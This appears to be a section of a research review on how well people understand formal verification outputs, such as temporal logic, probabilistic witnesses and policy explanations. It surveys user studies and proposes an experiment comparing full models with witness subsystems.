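The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students thought "x until y" could be true even if y never happens. If the same difference between reading and writing holds for probability bounds, reviewers will make fewer mistakes by putting the makers' formula into words than by writing their own. But the study did not cover minimal and maximal probabilities, so it cannot show how often people confuse a universal bound with an existential one.

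### Whether size predicts understanding

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Almost every increase in complexity made people slower. Extra lines and newly defined concepts had a much bigger effect than repeated variables.

In the two experiments on signal temporal logic, neither the length nor the nesting of a specification significantly predicted whether people answered correctly. This is compatible with the results on decision sets, since people may take longer over a complex text without making more mistakes. The specifications were also fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols in the first experiment and 43 to 97 in the second, so little can be concluded from them about the difference between a model with 66,718 states and a witness with 415.

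If new concepts are what slows readers down, the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. A witness with 83 states that follow one repeated pattern may be easier to read than one with 15 states that each need their own explanation. Counting labels, as SWITSS can, comes closer to counting concepts, but nobody has tested whether witnesses with fewer labels are easier to understand.

In a witness, unlike in the full model, fail stands for omitted states as well as real crashes. A reader who forgets this will take 0.145 for the robot's worst-case crash probability, which is actually 0.095.

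In one study, people did better with a much more compact explanation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of teams of robots in diagrams that show which tasks come before which. In its largest search-and-rescue example, the diagrams had 8 nodes, against 534 for an older method that draws a separate graph for each robot. Twenty participants used both kinds of summary and answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the older method's graphs.

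Size may not be the reason, however. The new summaries also came with a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules, and they showed which robots worked together, which participants had to work out from the older graphs. A witness leaves out states but adds no such information, so the result only weakly supports the idea that a smaller model is easier to understand.

### Performance and ratings

The same participants hardly noticed the improvement, even though Boggess and colleagues had told them how many questions they had answered correctly. They rated each kind of summary on seven scales, including understanding and satisfaction, and the new kind scored significantly higher only on completeness.

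In a second study by Boggess and colleagues, 21 people read answers to questions such as "When do the robots do this task?" and then predicted what the robots would do. The new explanations distinguished between conditions that must hold and conditions that may be needed. Participants predicted correctly more often with these explanations for all three types of question, and this time also rated them higher on all seven scales. Ratings can therefore match performance, but researchers cannot assume that they will.

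In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) approximated an agent's behaviour with a decision tree and had a language model explain each action from the path through the tree. Their 29 participants predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, and 18 times as high as with a plain listing of the same path. The plain listing may therefore have been worse than no explanation.

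Participants predicted about as well with the language model's explanations as with a human expert's, but they preferred the expert's. They did not significantly prefer the language model's explanations to ones based on raw observations, even though those had led to much worse predictions.

They also could not reliably detect false statements in the explanations. So if a language model describes a witness in words, someone has to check the description separately, because the certificate covers only the numbers. The large effect of wording also suggests that even a short list of states and probabilities may not help readers much. But predicting one action is a different task from judging a bound, which depends on many possible runs.

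In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) worked with 13 engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, a group closer to real reviewers. The engineers first looked at a model checker's raw output for an airbag system. They then saw a counterexample for a power steering system, with an explanation that named the inconsistent components and highlighted the states and variables involved. Most found the explanation better and quicker to understand.

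This is encouraging for drawings that highlight the important states, as those from SWITSS do. However, the engineers judged their own understanding, and the study had no control group. They also saw the explanation second, after some practice, although the second system was more complex. Each counterexample was a single run without probabilities, so the study did not test whether people can follow many runs at once.

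### Looking for a fault

A reviewer needs to notice when something is wrong. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) studied this with a program that shows video clips of a simulated self-driving car. Users choose from menus what should happen in a clip, such as the car starting in lane 1 and ending in lane 4. The program translates their choices into temporal logic and finds matching clips.

In the first study, 38 people without special training matched such queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. So people can read simple temporal logic if the interface hides the symbols. However, the participants did not have to consider every possible run. Most of their mistakes came from confusing the cars' positions or ignoring a condition on the middle of the clip.

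In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to cause collisions. Eight students could query the program, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which shows a fixed selection of important clips. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five.

The HIGHLIGHTS group had started with better guesses. After two example clips, four of its five members had named the right trigger, compared with two of the eight in the other group. Three of the five then switched to a vaguer answer, and members of this group complained that they could not choose clips to test their ideas. The groups were too small for a statistical test, and one of the researchers sat with each student throughout.

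A witness, like a set of clips, is a fixed selection. It proves a bound, which clips do not, but a reviewer who suspects a fault may still want to test that suspicion. A review tool could let people delete or restore states, or change a probability, and see at once whether the bound still holds.

### A direct test

A direct test would give people an accurate description of a system, a claimed bound, and a model that may contain planted errors. One group would see the full model, another would see a witness, and a third would see a decision tree. This comparison needs an existential bound because a decision tree describes only one scheduler. A second experiment could compare the full model with a witness for a universal bound. A program should check the calculations beforehand in every group, so that participants only have to judge whether the model fits the system.

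The delivery robot example illustrates the kinds of error to plant in the model. In each row of the table, the real robot differs from the model in one respect, and the claim is the universal bound of 0.85.

| Real robot | Visible in the witness {s0, a, b}? | True minimum | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers from b with 0.4, not 0.8 | Yes | 0.84 | False |
| Delivers from c with 0.2, not 0.5 | No | 0.875 | True |
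| Has a third route, which always leads to c | Yes, as a missing action in s0 | 0.5 | False |
| Matches the model | – | 0.905 | True |

Researchers should record which errors people find and whether they approve the claim. Someone who sees only the witness cannot find the error in c, but can still correctly approve the bound. Someone with the full model may find that error and wrongly reject the bound. About half the claims should be false, because the experiments on temporal logic suggest that people tend to approve too readily. Researchers should also ask participants for the system's actual probability of failure, to find out whether readers of the witness mistake omitted states for real crashes.

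The robot model is too small for the test because its witness leaves out only one state. The consensus protocol with 272 states would be more suitable, as it has an existential witness of 15 states for a threshold of 0.1. To make the comparison fair, people with the full model should also get its source text and a simulator. Otherwise the witness could give better results merely because nobody can read a table of 272 states.

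Researchers can isolate the effect of size by restoring some of the deleted states. The larger subsystem is still a witness for the same bound, so they can compare versions with 15, 30 and 60 states. They can also choose whether the restored states repeat a familiar pattern or introduce something new. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes a similar design for decision sets. The study varied length, new concepts and repeated terms separately, and measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction.

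The participants should be engineers who review systems. Suppose 50% of people given the full model find a planted error, compared with 70% of those given the witness. If each person judges one model, an experiment needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer are enough if each person judges several models in different formats, but a study with 13 or 20 participants would probably miss an improvement of this size.
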